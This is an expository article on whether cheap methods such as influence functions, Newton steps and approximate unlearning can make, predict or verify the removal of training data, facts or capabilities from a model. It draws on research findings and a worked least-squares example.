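# Can cheap approximations verify that a model update removed what it was meant to remove?

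## What does it mean for an update to have removed something from a model?

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove the effect of certain training examples, a fact, or an ability from a trained model. Interest in it grew from about 2016 with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and its "right to be forgotten", and later spread to copyrighted works and dangerous knowledge, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) recount in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. The dependable way to remove training data is to train a new model without it. Retraining a large model for every request takes too much computation, so much of the field looks for less demanding ways to change the existing model.

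Suppose a hospital has trained an image classifier to sort chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, and a patient asks the hospital to remove her forty images. The hospital deletes the files, but this doesn't change the classifier's weights, the several million numbers that make it up, which are stored separately. Training started with random weights and adjusted them in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm showed the model a small batch of images and computed the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers move away from the correct labels. It then computed the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly, and moved each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The patient's images helped determine some of those steps, and every later step started from weights that her images had already shifted. According to *Auditing of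 Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026), an outsider who can only query the model can often recover information left behind in this way.

If the hospital now tells the patient that her data is no longer in the model, it makes a removal claim. The hospital is the provider, the party that holds the model and makes the claim. The auditor is the party that decides whether to believe the claim, perhaps a regulator or a court. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) assumes an honest provider but still requires the provider to convince the user that the new model could have arisen without her data.

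### Data, facts and capabilities

The patient wants the hospital to remove the influence of particular training data. Her images are the forget set, everyone else's are the retain set, and a retrained model is one that the hospital trains from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining guarantees this kind of removal, because images that were never used in training cannot have affected the weights. If the retrained model still diagnoses the patient correctly, that does not mean the removal failed, because the model learned about lung disease from other people's images.

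Other requests aim at a fact or a concept, such as someone's phone number or the look of a cartoon character. Retraining without the forget set may not remove it, because the retain set may still teach it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training images all carry Creative Commons licences. Its developers used no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the training images included snapshots people had taken at Disney World, and the model can draw something very like him. One could widen the forget set, but it is unclear where to stop. Removing every official image of Spiderman would leave the Halloween costumes, but removing comic books, spiders and everything red and blue would damage much that nobody asked to remove.

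Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured the effect for text. They trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected passages of 50 tokens (word fragments) whose second half a model reproduced exactly when given the first. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages word for word. Some passages still had near-duplicates or shorter fragments in the data, and others were predictable anyway, such as sequences that count upwards. A stricter filter, which also deleted partial matches, reduced this to about 1%. The first retraining was therefore a complete removal if the forget set is the list of exact passages, but it failed for about 40% of them if the aim was a model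 that cannot produce them.

Capabilities are even harder to trace to specific training files. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) notes that a model that has lost specific chemical synthesis pathways may rebuild the ability by recombining harmless chemistry it kept. The same paper regards privacy requests as the most workable use of unlearning because they concern identifiable data points. For facts and capabilities, the natural check is a recovery test, which tries to get the supposedly removed information back out of the model. A retrained model can serve as a comparison in this test, but it does not define success.

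Conversely, a filter on the hospital's website could stop the classifier from ever returning an answer about this patient while leaving her images' influence on the weights unchanged. Bogen and colleagues call this suppression and distinguish it from removal. If a removal claim does not name its target, an auditor cannot tell which of the two would satisfy it.

### Why there is no single retrained model

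Even for data removal, where retraining defines success, retraining can produce many different sets of weights. Training starts from random weights, takes the data in random order and, for images, usually adds random crops and flips. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on the same small images, changing only the random seeds. The networks had similar overall accuracy, with an average of 94.42% and a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. But they disagreed on individual images. For example, 36% of the networks labeled one test image correctly, while 61% labeled another correctly.

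Jordan also varied the sources of randomness separately. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, produced as much variation as changing everything at once, and slightly changing a single initial weight produced nearly as much. When every seed was fixed, each run produced the same network. Fixing the seeds makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't make the result the only correct one, since other seeds would have been just as legitimate.

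The hospital's case depends on individual images, which is where the disagreement lies. If its updated classifier mislabels one of the patient's X-rays and one retrained classifier gets it right, the difference may come from the seed alone. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore define unlearning as a process that, applied after training on a record, produces the same distribution of models as never training on it. Under this definition, whether two models have the same weights doesn't establish whether they had the same training data.

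An evaluation has to sample that variation properly, and many do not. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) finds that researchers commonly repeat the unlearning step with several seeds but always start from the same trained model. Results typically differ more between starting models than between these repeats. Some unlearning methods are deterministic, so repeating them from the same model gives the same result every time and shows none of this variation.

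Developers train language models in stages, and the order of those stages can affect the result of unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets, varying when the forget set appeared. They then applied the same unlearning procedure to each model, using only gradients from the forget set. The change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by more than 20% between training orders, and unlearning was generally slowest when the forget set came last. They also prove that, for a simple linear model, the gap between the predictions of two models trained in different orders grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps. After enough steps, at most one of the two can be close to any given retrained model.

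A provider with complete records could reply that the right comparison is a model retrained through the original stages in the same order. That seems fair, but the provider must then know the order and use a method that accounts for it. The proof does not cover methods that also use the retain set.

### Exact unlearning and its price

Exact unlearning is removal that gives the same distribution of models as retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to achieve it with less computation than full retraining, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The hospital would split its X-rays into, say, 20 shards, train one model on each with no exchange between them, and let the 20 models vote on every new image. If all the patient's images lie in one shard, the hospital retrains only that shard's model. Slicing shortens this retraining further. Each model receives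 its shard in portions, and the hospital stores the weights before adding each portion, so retraining can restart from the last weights stored before her images were added. On average, slicing speeds up retraining by at most 1.5 times.

The savings from sharding shrink as requests accumulate, because the requests fall in different shards. With S shards and a batch of K requests, the expected share of the data that needs retraining is about 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K. For 20 shards, that is 34% for 8 requests and 95% for 60, which is consistent with the finding of Bourtoule and colleagues that the advantage disappears once requests exceed about three times the number of shards.

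Accuracy suffers as well, because each voting model is trained on only a fraction of the data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder task with a thousand classes, the speedup was only 1.36 times, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. In a related test with ten shards, starting every shard from a model already trained on public images reduced the loss to under one point. But the guarantee then doesn't cover the public images, because all the shards share them.

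SISA also has to be in place before training begins, so it can't be applied to most language models now in use, which were trained without it. Its guarantee also assumes that people's deletion requests don't depend on the models they see. A patient who asks for deletion because the published classifier got her diagnosis wrong violates that assumption. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* describes a practical attack on SISA, tested on three standard image datasets, in which requests depend on earlier models.

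### Measuring "close enough"

Approximate unlearning uses little compute to change the trained model so that it resembles a retrained one. The resemblance may be in the weights or in the behaviour, and Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) organise their survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* around this distinction. Some methods continue training on the retain set alone, others increase the loss on the forget set, and others use the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, and so whether the loss around the current weights rises steeply or stays flat. An influence function uses the gradient and the Hessian to estimate where the weights would settle if some examples were left out of training. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with ten million weights has a Hessian with a hundred trillion entries.

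To say how good a resemblance is, researchers borrow a definition from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. An unlearned model and a retrained model are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in S) + δ,

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. The probabilities run over the randomness in training and unlearning. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit. When both are zero the two distributions coincide and the unlearning is exact, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a systematic review of the field.

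The number ε means little until one turns it into the performance of a test. Imagine that someone flips a fair coin, hands the auditor either the unlearned or a retrained model accordingly, and asks which it is. The auditor can raise a false alarm (calling a retrained model unlearned) or miss a detection (the reverse). *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) restates the definition as limits on these two error rates. In the form that *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) gives, with a for the false-alarm rate and m for the rate of missed detections, they are

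a + e^ε m ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε a + m ≥ 1 − δ.

Adding the two inequalities shows that the average error, (a + m)/2, is at least (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). So when δ = 0, no test can be right more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time.

| ε | Largest factor by which the model can shift the odds (e^ε) | Best possible accuracy at even odds, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | about 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
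| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |

At ε = 0.1 the auditor can do little better than guess. At ε = 5 the certificate allows for a test that is almost never wrong, so it guarantees almost nothing, although the real unlearned model may be much harder to recognise than this worst case. Both examples assume, by convention, that the auditor starts at even odds. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives a version for any starting belief, in which the evidence can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, an auditor who starts out 90% sure that a model is an unlearned one can become at most 96% sure.

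Even a model retrained from scratch on the retain set can fail to meet a small ε. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) reports that a statistical test set to tolerate differences up to ε = 0.1 still distinguished a retrained model from others trained from scratch on the same retain set with a different batch size or half as many steps. A provider that quotes ε therefore has to fix the whole training recipe along with the data. ε also doesn't measure what a model can learn from the retain set. The language models that completed 40% of their deleted passages were themselves retrained models, so a model that matched them exactly (ε = 0) would complete those passages too.

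Auditors test closeness with membership inference, a statistical test of whether an example was used in training. Models tend to be more confident, and to have a lower loss, on examples they trained on. In the simplest version, the auditor measures the classifier's loss on one of the patient's X-rays and concludes that she was in the training data if the loss is unusually low. Stronger versions, known as likelihood-ratio tests, compare the result with models trained with and without the image. After unlearning, the test should do no better than it does on a retrained model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues turn the success rate of such tests into a lower limit on ε, which can refute a provider's stated figure but cannot confirm it, since a better test might succeed where theirs did not.

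### Making, predicting and verifying

The main candidates for methods that need little compute are influence functions, approximate unlearning and closed-form edits, which calculate a change to the weights directly from a formula without further training. A provider might use any of them to make a removal by changing the weights. It might instead use them to predict the effect of a removal, for instance so that the hospital can learn how much accuracy it would lose if a thousand patients withdrew. Or it might use them to verify a removal by producing evidence on which an auditor can rely.

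Predicting the effect of a removal, making the removal and verifying it have different requirements. A hospital may still be able to use a prediction that is off by a third to identify which withdrawals would hurt most, but the same error in making a removal stays in the model. Verification requires evidence that would be different if the removal had failed.

A removal can succeed and still be hard to verify. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows this for training without the data, the one removal method whose success nobody disputes. Luo, Yin and colleagues trained 502 models on two datasets, leaving out single examples, and checked whether a membership inference test could detect each deletion while keeping false alarms below a set limit. The test beat chance on average but missed many deletions. For 7.8% of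 the examples, it detected the deletion only when it used more of the model's internal activity than the final classification step does, and it never detected some other deletions. So a test that finds no sign of a deletion has not shown that the data is still there. A test can also report a complete removal too early. If a hospital must remove two patients' data and the test reacts to only one of them, it can report that the removal is complete when the other patient's data is still in the model.

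The most serious problem arises when the same approximation is used both to make the removal and to verify it. Suppose an influence function estimates that the patient's images raised a certain weight by 0.02, but retraining without them would show that they raised it by 0.05. The hospital subtracts 0.02, then checks its work by comparing that change with the influence function's estimate. The two match, so the check finds no error, even though 0.03 of the images' effect remains. The check would pass however bad the estimate was, because it compares the estimate with itself.

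A looser form of the same circularity appears when a provider adjusts an update until it passes a test and then presents the pass as proof. Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model met one criterion for successful unlearning but failed another, and they warn that providers could choose which results to show. To avoid this circularity, verification has to draw on something the update did not use. For training data, that could be models retrained without the forget set, at least at a feasible scale. For a fact or a capability, it would be a recovery test that the provider could not have tuned the update to pass.

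## How can a formula predict the effect of deleting training data?

An influence function starts from the trained model and estimates the effect of deleting an example without retraining. It calculates how the best weights begin to shift when that example counts slightly less, then extends that shift to full deletion. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how single observations affect a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

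### Deriving the influence function

Let θ₀ be the model's trained weights, which minimise the total loss over all training examples. We can delete an example z gradually by multiplying its loss by 1 − t and raising t from 0, where z counts fully, to 1, where it is gone. Let θ(t) be weights that minimise the reweighted total for a given t. Then θ(0) = θ₀, and θ(1) gives the weights of a model retrained without z.

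The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every t

(gradient of the total loss at θ(t)) − t × (gradient of z's loss at θ(t)) = 0.

Now differentiate this equation with respect to t, at t = 0. The first term changes only because the weights move, and the Hessian H of the total loss converts a movement of the weights into a change of gradient, so it contributes H θ′(0). The second term contributes −g, where g is the gradient of z's loss at the trained weights. Hence H θ′(0) − g = 0, or

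θ′(0) = H⁻¹g.

This is the speed at which the weights start to move as z loses weight. The influence function assumes that they keep that speed all the way to t = 1:

θ(1) ≈ θ₀ + H⁻¹g.

The inverse Hessian makes the movement large in directions where the loss is flat, because moving the parameters that way barely raises the loss on the other examples. It makes the movement small in directions where the loss curves sharply.

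Often the hospital cares less about the weights than about a particular prediction. By the chain rule, the loss on a test image changes by approximately g_test · H⁻¹g, the gradient of that loss multiplied by the change in the weights. A positive result means that deleting z would make the model worse on that image. For several deletions, the influence function adds up the separate estimates, so a provider that has computed them once can estimate the effect of any combination of withdrawals.

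### The Newton step

A second formula starts from the loss on the retain set. At the trained weights the gradient of that loss is −g, because the full gradient is zero and z's share has gone. Newton's method fits a quadratic bowl to the loss at the current weights and jumps to the bottom of the bowl. One such jump gives

θ(1) ≈ θ₀ + H_retain⁻¹ g,

where g is now the summed gradient of everything in the forget set. The only difference from the influence function is that the Hessian leaves out the deleted examples. If the loss is quadratic, the bowl is the loss itself and the jump lands exactly on the retrained model. The extra accuracy costs computation, since each new forget set needs a new inverse, while the influence function reuses one inverse for all of them. Some certified unlearning methods also start from a Newton step and add random noise to it.

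### A worked example

A small example is the model y = θx, which has a single weight, fit by least squares to the points (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6). The loss on a point is ½(y − θx)², its gradient is −x(y − θx), and its second derivative is x². The best weight is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², or 15/6 = 2.5. The Hessian of the total loss is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

The point to delete, (1, 1), has gradient −1 × (1 − 2.5) = 1.5. The influence function gives 2.5 + 1.5/6 = 2.75. Without that point the Hessian is 5, so the Newton step gives 2.5 + 1.5/5 = 2.8. Refitting to the other two points also gives 14/5 = 2.8.

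The point (2, 6) has gradient −2 × (6 − 5) = −2. The influence function gives 2.5 − 2/6, about 2.17. The Hessian of the remaining data is only 2, so the Newton step gives 2.5 − 2/2 = 1.5, which again matches refitting (3/2).

| Deleted point | Leverage | Refitted θ | Influence function | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/6 | 2.80 | 2.75 | 2.80 |
| (1, 2) | 1/6 | 2.60 | 2.58 | 2.60 |
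| (2, 6) | 2/3 | 1.50 | 2.17 | 1.50 |

The influence function predicts five sixths of the true change in θ for deleting (1, 1), but only a third for deleting (2, 6). It underestimates the change because it uses the initial curvature of 6 throughout, whereas the actual curvature decreases as a point loses weight, so each further equal reduction in weight moves θ more. When (2, 6) has lost half its weight, the best θ is 9/4 = 2.25, a fall of 0.25. Removing the other half lowers θ by another 0.75.

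Statisticians call a point's share of the curvature its leverage, h. Here h is x² divided by the sum of x² over all three points, which gives 1/6 for each of the first two points and 2/3 for the third. In least squares, the true change equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − h: 0.25 ÷ 5/6 = 0.3 and −0.333 ÷ 1/3 = −1. The correction is needed because a high-leverage point pulls the fitted line towards itself. A line fitted to the other two points misses (2, 6) by 3, but the line fitted to all three misses it by only 1. The influence estimate uses the gradient from the smaller miss, so it understates the effect of deleting the point.

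Deleting a high-leverage point doesn't always change the model. If the third point had been (2, 3), it would lie exactly on the line through the origin that best fits the other two. Its gradient would be zero, and the formula would correctly predict that deleting it changes nothing. But when a high-leverage point doesn't fit the pattern of the rest, deleting it has a large effect, and the formula misses most of that effect. In the hospital, such a point could be a patient with a rare condition whose X-rays resemble nobody else's. If the hospital subtracted the influence estimate from its model, the most influence would remain from this kind of patient.

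The error can grow further when we use the formula to predict a change in test loss. Deleting (2, 6) moves θ from 2.5 to 1.5, which raises the loss at a test point (1, 3) from 0.125 to 1.125, an increase of 1. The chain rule predicts an increase of only about 0.17, which is the slope of the test loss at θ = 2.5 (−0.5) times the estimated change in θ (−0.333). This prediction is too low because it understates the change in θ and ignores the curvature of the test loss.

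### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires three conditions. First, the loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Such a loss has an invertible Hessian and a single minimum, so every random seed leads to the same retrained weights once training has finished. Second, training must have finished, because the derivation sets the gradient to zero. Otherwise, retraining changes the weights partly through extra training, which has nothing to do with the deletion. Third, the deletion must be small enough for the initial rate of change in the weights to give a good estimate of their total change. Deep networks violate the first two conditions, often badly.

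The loss must also be smooth. Koh and Liang tested the influence function on a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp kink, and it considerably overestimated the effects of deletion. When they computed it with a slightly rounded version of the same loss, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of actual retraining on the 100 most influential training images.

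### Checks against retraining

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and turns the sum into a probability. It meets the assumptions well if training includes regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Koh and Liang trained a ten-class version, with 7,840 parameters, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. For each of the 500, they retrained the model without that image, and the change in the test loss closely matched the estimate.

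Leverage helps to explain this success. In a regression like this one, the leverages of the training examples add up to at most the number of parameters (in the worked example, 1/6 + 1/6 + 2/3 = 1). With 55,000 images and 7,840 parameters, the average leverage is at most about 0.14, and regularisation lowers it further. However, because the 500 images were selected using the formula's estimates, the check could not find an image whose influence the formula had wrongly estimated as near zero.

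Deletion requests may also arrive in groups, for example when a whole clinic withdraws its patients' records. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested the formula on groups in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using logistic regression on five datasets, including hospital readmissions and spam. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They tried to make the formula fail by choosing examples that would act together, such as clusters of similar points. The formula still ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between estimated and actual effects, where 1 means the same order. But the estimated effects were often far off in size and almost always too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. The Newton step came much closer to the actual effects.

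Such errors matter less for ranking the clinics than for removing their data, but there is no general guarantee that the ranking will be good. Koh and colleagues constructed data on which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs. Their proof that influence functions underestimate the Newton step covers only special cases, such as removing several copies of one point. In that case the leverages of the copies add up, so removing four copies with leverage 0.2 each has an actual effect about five times the estimate.

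### When parameters are as numerous as examples

With more parameters per example, average leverage can rise towards 1, and the underestimate then affects typical points as well as unusual ones. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, proposed dividing each example's estimate by 1 − h before adding the estimates. This amounts to adding a separate Newton step for each example. In the worked example, it is exact for any one deletion. For deleting both (1, 1) and (1, 2), it gives 2.9, compared with 2.83 from the plain influence function and a true value of 3. It falls short because it ignores how deleting one point raises the leverage of the other.

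Their tests used logistic regression on images, text and audio, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. The rescaled estimates were close to the retrained results on all five datasets, while the ordinary ones were typically too small. On a dataset of dogs and fish with 2,048 features but only 1,800 images, the ordinary influence function was accurate only with strong regularisation. Another test added a mislabelled image to the training data, as an attacker might do to poison a model. The ordinary formula tended to underestimate how much removing the image would change the model's prediction, and the rescaled one was much closer.

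Older proofs of accuracy assume strong convexity everywhere, so they do not explain these results. Logistic regression lacks this property because its loss flattens out as the weights grow and the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. Regularisation restores strong convexity in principle, but the usual penalty is so small that the resulting error bounds are enormous. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) assumes strong convexity only near the point where the Newton step lands, and a Hessian that changes slowly on the way there.

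They then worked out the errors for logistic regression on random Gaussian data with n examples, d parameters and k random deletions, when k and d are both much smaller than √n. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the typical distances are

Newton step to retrained model: kd/n²

influence function to Newton step: (k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2))/n².

Both errors shrink quickly as the dataset grows. The ratio of the influence function's error to the Newton step's is √(k/d) + √(d/k), so with d = 400 parameters and k = 4 deletions, the influence function's error is roughly ten times larger. But people who ask for deletion are rarely a random sample. For the worst possible choice of k examples, with k much larger than d, both errors grow like k²/n² and the Newton step loses its clear advantage.

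The common assumptions can fail in even simpler models. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, consider least squares with a penalty on large weights, where the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, n. Earlier theory assumes that the curvature of each example's loss is neither too large nor too close to zero in any direction. If the features are kept small enough to meet the upper limit, the curvature in most directions comes only from the example's share of the penalty, which shrinks to zero as n grows and so violates the lower limit. They prove that a single Newton step can still work, but only if the number of deletions grows more slowly than the fourth root of n, which is about 32 for a million examples.

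### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

Building the Hessian for n examples and p parameters takes about np² operations, and inverting it takes about p³, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. For a network with ten million weights, p³ is 10²¹. The formula requires only the product of the inverse with one vector, not the whole inverse. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without constructing the matrix, using about as much computation as a gradient takes, and several methods compute the inverse product from such multiplications.

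Most methods change the matrix before inverting it. A network's Hessian can have directions of zero curvature, where the inverse is undefined, or negative curvature, where the inverse gives a step in the wrong direction. The usual substitute is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in the weights and so never has negative curvature. Practitioners then add a positive number λ to every diagonal entry, which is called damping. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows that damping has the same effect as penalising movement away from the trained weights. Along a direction with curvature c, the estimated change is proportional to 1/(c + λ) instead of 1/c, so it is half as large as it should be when c equals λ. In the worked example, a damping of 2 would shrink the estimated change for (1,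 1) from 0.25 to 0.19. The value of λ must also be chosen, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), for instance, treats it as a setting to tune.

Conjugate gradients, a standard numerical method, computes the inverse product by minimizing a quadratic function step by step. It would give the exact answer after p steps, but users stop far earlier and accept the remaining error. Each step requires a pass through all the training data, and the method works poorly with small random batches because they add noise.

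LiSSA (linear time stochastic second-order algorithm) is designed for random batches. It uses the series 1/c = 1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + …, replacing c with the Hessian, scaled down so that the series converges. The series converges much more slowly in flat directions than in steep ones. If c is 0.5, ten terms give 99.9% of the answer, but if c is 0.01, a hundred terms give only 63%. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping early therefore acts as extra, hidden damping. They also found that the flat directions it suppresses are essential for good estimates.

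The random batches add a sampling error that more steps do not remove. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, showed that LiSSA may not converge if the batches are too small, and calculated suitable settings from the size of the Hessian's curvature. With a damping of 5, an image classifier with 11 million parameters needed about 150 steps, and Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, needed about 2,000. By their formula, the number of steps is inversely proportional to the damping, so Mistral would need about 20,000 steps with a damping of 0.5.

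Kronecker-factored methods replace the curvature matrix with one that is easy to invert. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) ignores all interactions between layers. Within a layer, it assumes that the incoming signals are statistically independent of the gradients at the layer's output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a curvature matrix of a trillion entries, but under this assumption two matrices of a million entries each can replace it. A refined version, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions but corrects the amount of curvature along each one. The bias from these approximations doesn't shrink with more computation, unlike LiSSA's error.

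Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC's error is nevertheless much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. Their derivation assumes that EK-FAC has the correct directions, so only the amounts of curvature can be wrong. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found that this assumption failed in small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, and that the directions were further from the true ones in deeper networks.

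They also measured how much each simplification worsens the predictions, by comparing them with about 5,000 retrained networks per setting. More accurate approximations of the matrix consistently gave better predictions. In an eight-layer network after long training, the Kronecker assumptions caused about 92% of the error in the matrix, and ignoring interactions between layers caused 8%. Yet ignoring those interactions accounted for 47% of the lost agreement with retraining. A provider therefore can't judge its predictions by the numerical error of the inverse alone.

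Combining EK-FAC with LiSSA can recover some of the lost accuracy. Wang and colleagues used EK-FAC to speed up LiSSA's series, which then needed hundreds of steps instead of thousands. On a convolutional network (a common type of image classifier), the rank correlation between predicted and actual results of retraining was 0.25 with EK-FAC alone and 0.6 with the combined method, averaged over several trained models.

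*Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether influence functions could find the training examples relevant to a language model's output, using deliberately filtered training data. Of the three versions tested, K-FAC was the most consistent, and one that ignored curvature was the weakest. Finding relevant examples is easier than predicting how much the model would change without them, and a provider would need that prediction to know how much to subtract.

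## Why do these predictions go wrong in deep networks?

The influence function assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it, but a deep network's loss usually has many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching one. Koh and Liang nevertheless found that its predictions agreed well with retraining in a small image network of about 2,600 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested whether the same held for other networks.

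### The fragility experiments

They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because a network small enough for Iris has a Hessian they could compute and invert exactly. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared the estimated effects of deleting training flowers with the measured effects. In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it didn't. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so they had to add damping, and the estimated changes in the weights were far from the measured ones. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with an approximate one made little difference, so that approximation was not the main problem here.

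On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for the 2,600-parameter network but only 0.22 for ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 25 million parameters. These figures are for the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it. In the small network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and they dropped for training images with low estimated influence. This matters for deletion because most people who request it will not have supplied the most influential examples. Correlations were even lower in preliminary tests on groups, ranging from 0.01 to 0.21 on digits for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50.

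The largest test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. For each of two test images, Basu and colleagues deleted the 50 most influential training images one at a time. The correlations between estimated and measured effects were all below 0.15.

### Doubts about the ground truth

Basu and colleagues measured the true effect of a deletion by deleting the example and continuing training from the existing weights, rather than retraining from scratch. On ImageNet, they continued for about 5% of the original training time. They found this measurement unreliable. When they continued training for equally long without deleting anything, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one image in 1.2 million could easily have a smaller effect than that, so we can't tell from the ImageNet result whether the formula or the measurement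 was at fault. On smaller models, continued training and retraining from scratch gave similar weights and similar correlations.

Continued training can give the wrong answer about the effect of removing a record, even when the original training has finished. Suppose a model predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂, with both weights starting at 0, and trains on two records, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with the label 1. Training brings both weights to 1. Only the second record contains the feature x₂, so a model retrained from the start without that record would keep b at 0. But if the provider deletes the record and continues training, b stays at 1, because the model already fits the remaining record perfectly. The influence function also predicts no change, because a perfectly fitted record has a zero gradient. Its prediction therefore matches the supposed ground truth from continued training, even though the model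 retains everything it learned from the deleted record.

*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran et al., 2023) repeated the Iris experiments 50 times per setting and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. The paper attributes the earlier trend to a lack of repetition. However, it continued training only the last layer of each network and computed influence only for that layer. This is essentially logistic regression on fixed inputs from the earlier layers, so it avoids most of the difficulty that depth creates. On digits, the paper also found that accuracy was much lower for larger networks than for a small one.

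Their criticism of rank correlation is more persuasive. They show two experiments, each with a correlation of about 0.85. In one, the estimated effects closely follow the measured effects apart from their scale, while in the other the estimates are far off, so rank correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

### An accurate estimate of something else

Bae and colleagues divided the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

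- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained weights, as with b in the example above.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which holds the weights near their trained values.
- The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early, so that more training changes the model for reasons unrelated to the deletion.
- Linearisation error comes from assuming that the initial rate of change holds until the example is gone.
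- Solver error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian.

Researchers deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, and measured how much each of the five parts of the prediction error changed a network's outputs on the training data. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were the largest parts in neural networks for tables, images and text. For most networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. All five parts were small in logistic regression, which fits the good results from earlier tests on it.

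Setting aside the three large gaps leaves a quantity that they call the proximal Bregman response function. It consists of the weights θ that minimise

D(θ) − L(θ)/N + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ are the trained weights, N is the number of training examples, L is the loss on the deleted example and λ is the damping. D measures how far the model's predictions on the training data have moved from those of the trained model. With squared error, it is half the average squared difference. Minimising the whole expression pushes the loss on the deleted example up while keeping the other predictions, and the weights, close to what they were.

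Influence functions estimate this quantity well. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated change in test loss and three versions of the true change, for networks that Bae and colleagues trained on digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
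| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the result of retraining, and are not inherently fragile. That estimate may be enough for finding mislabelled or unusually influential examples.

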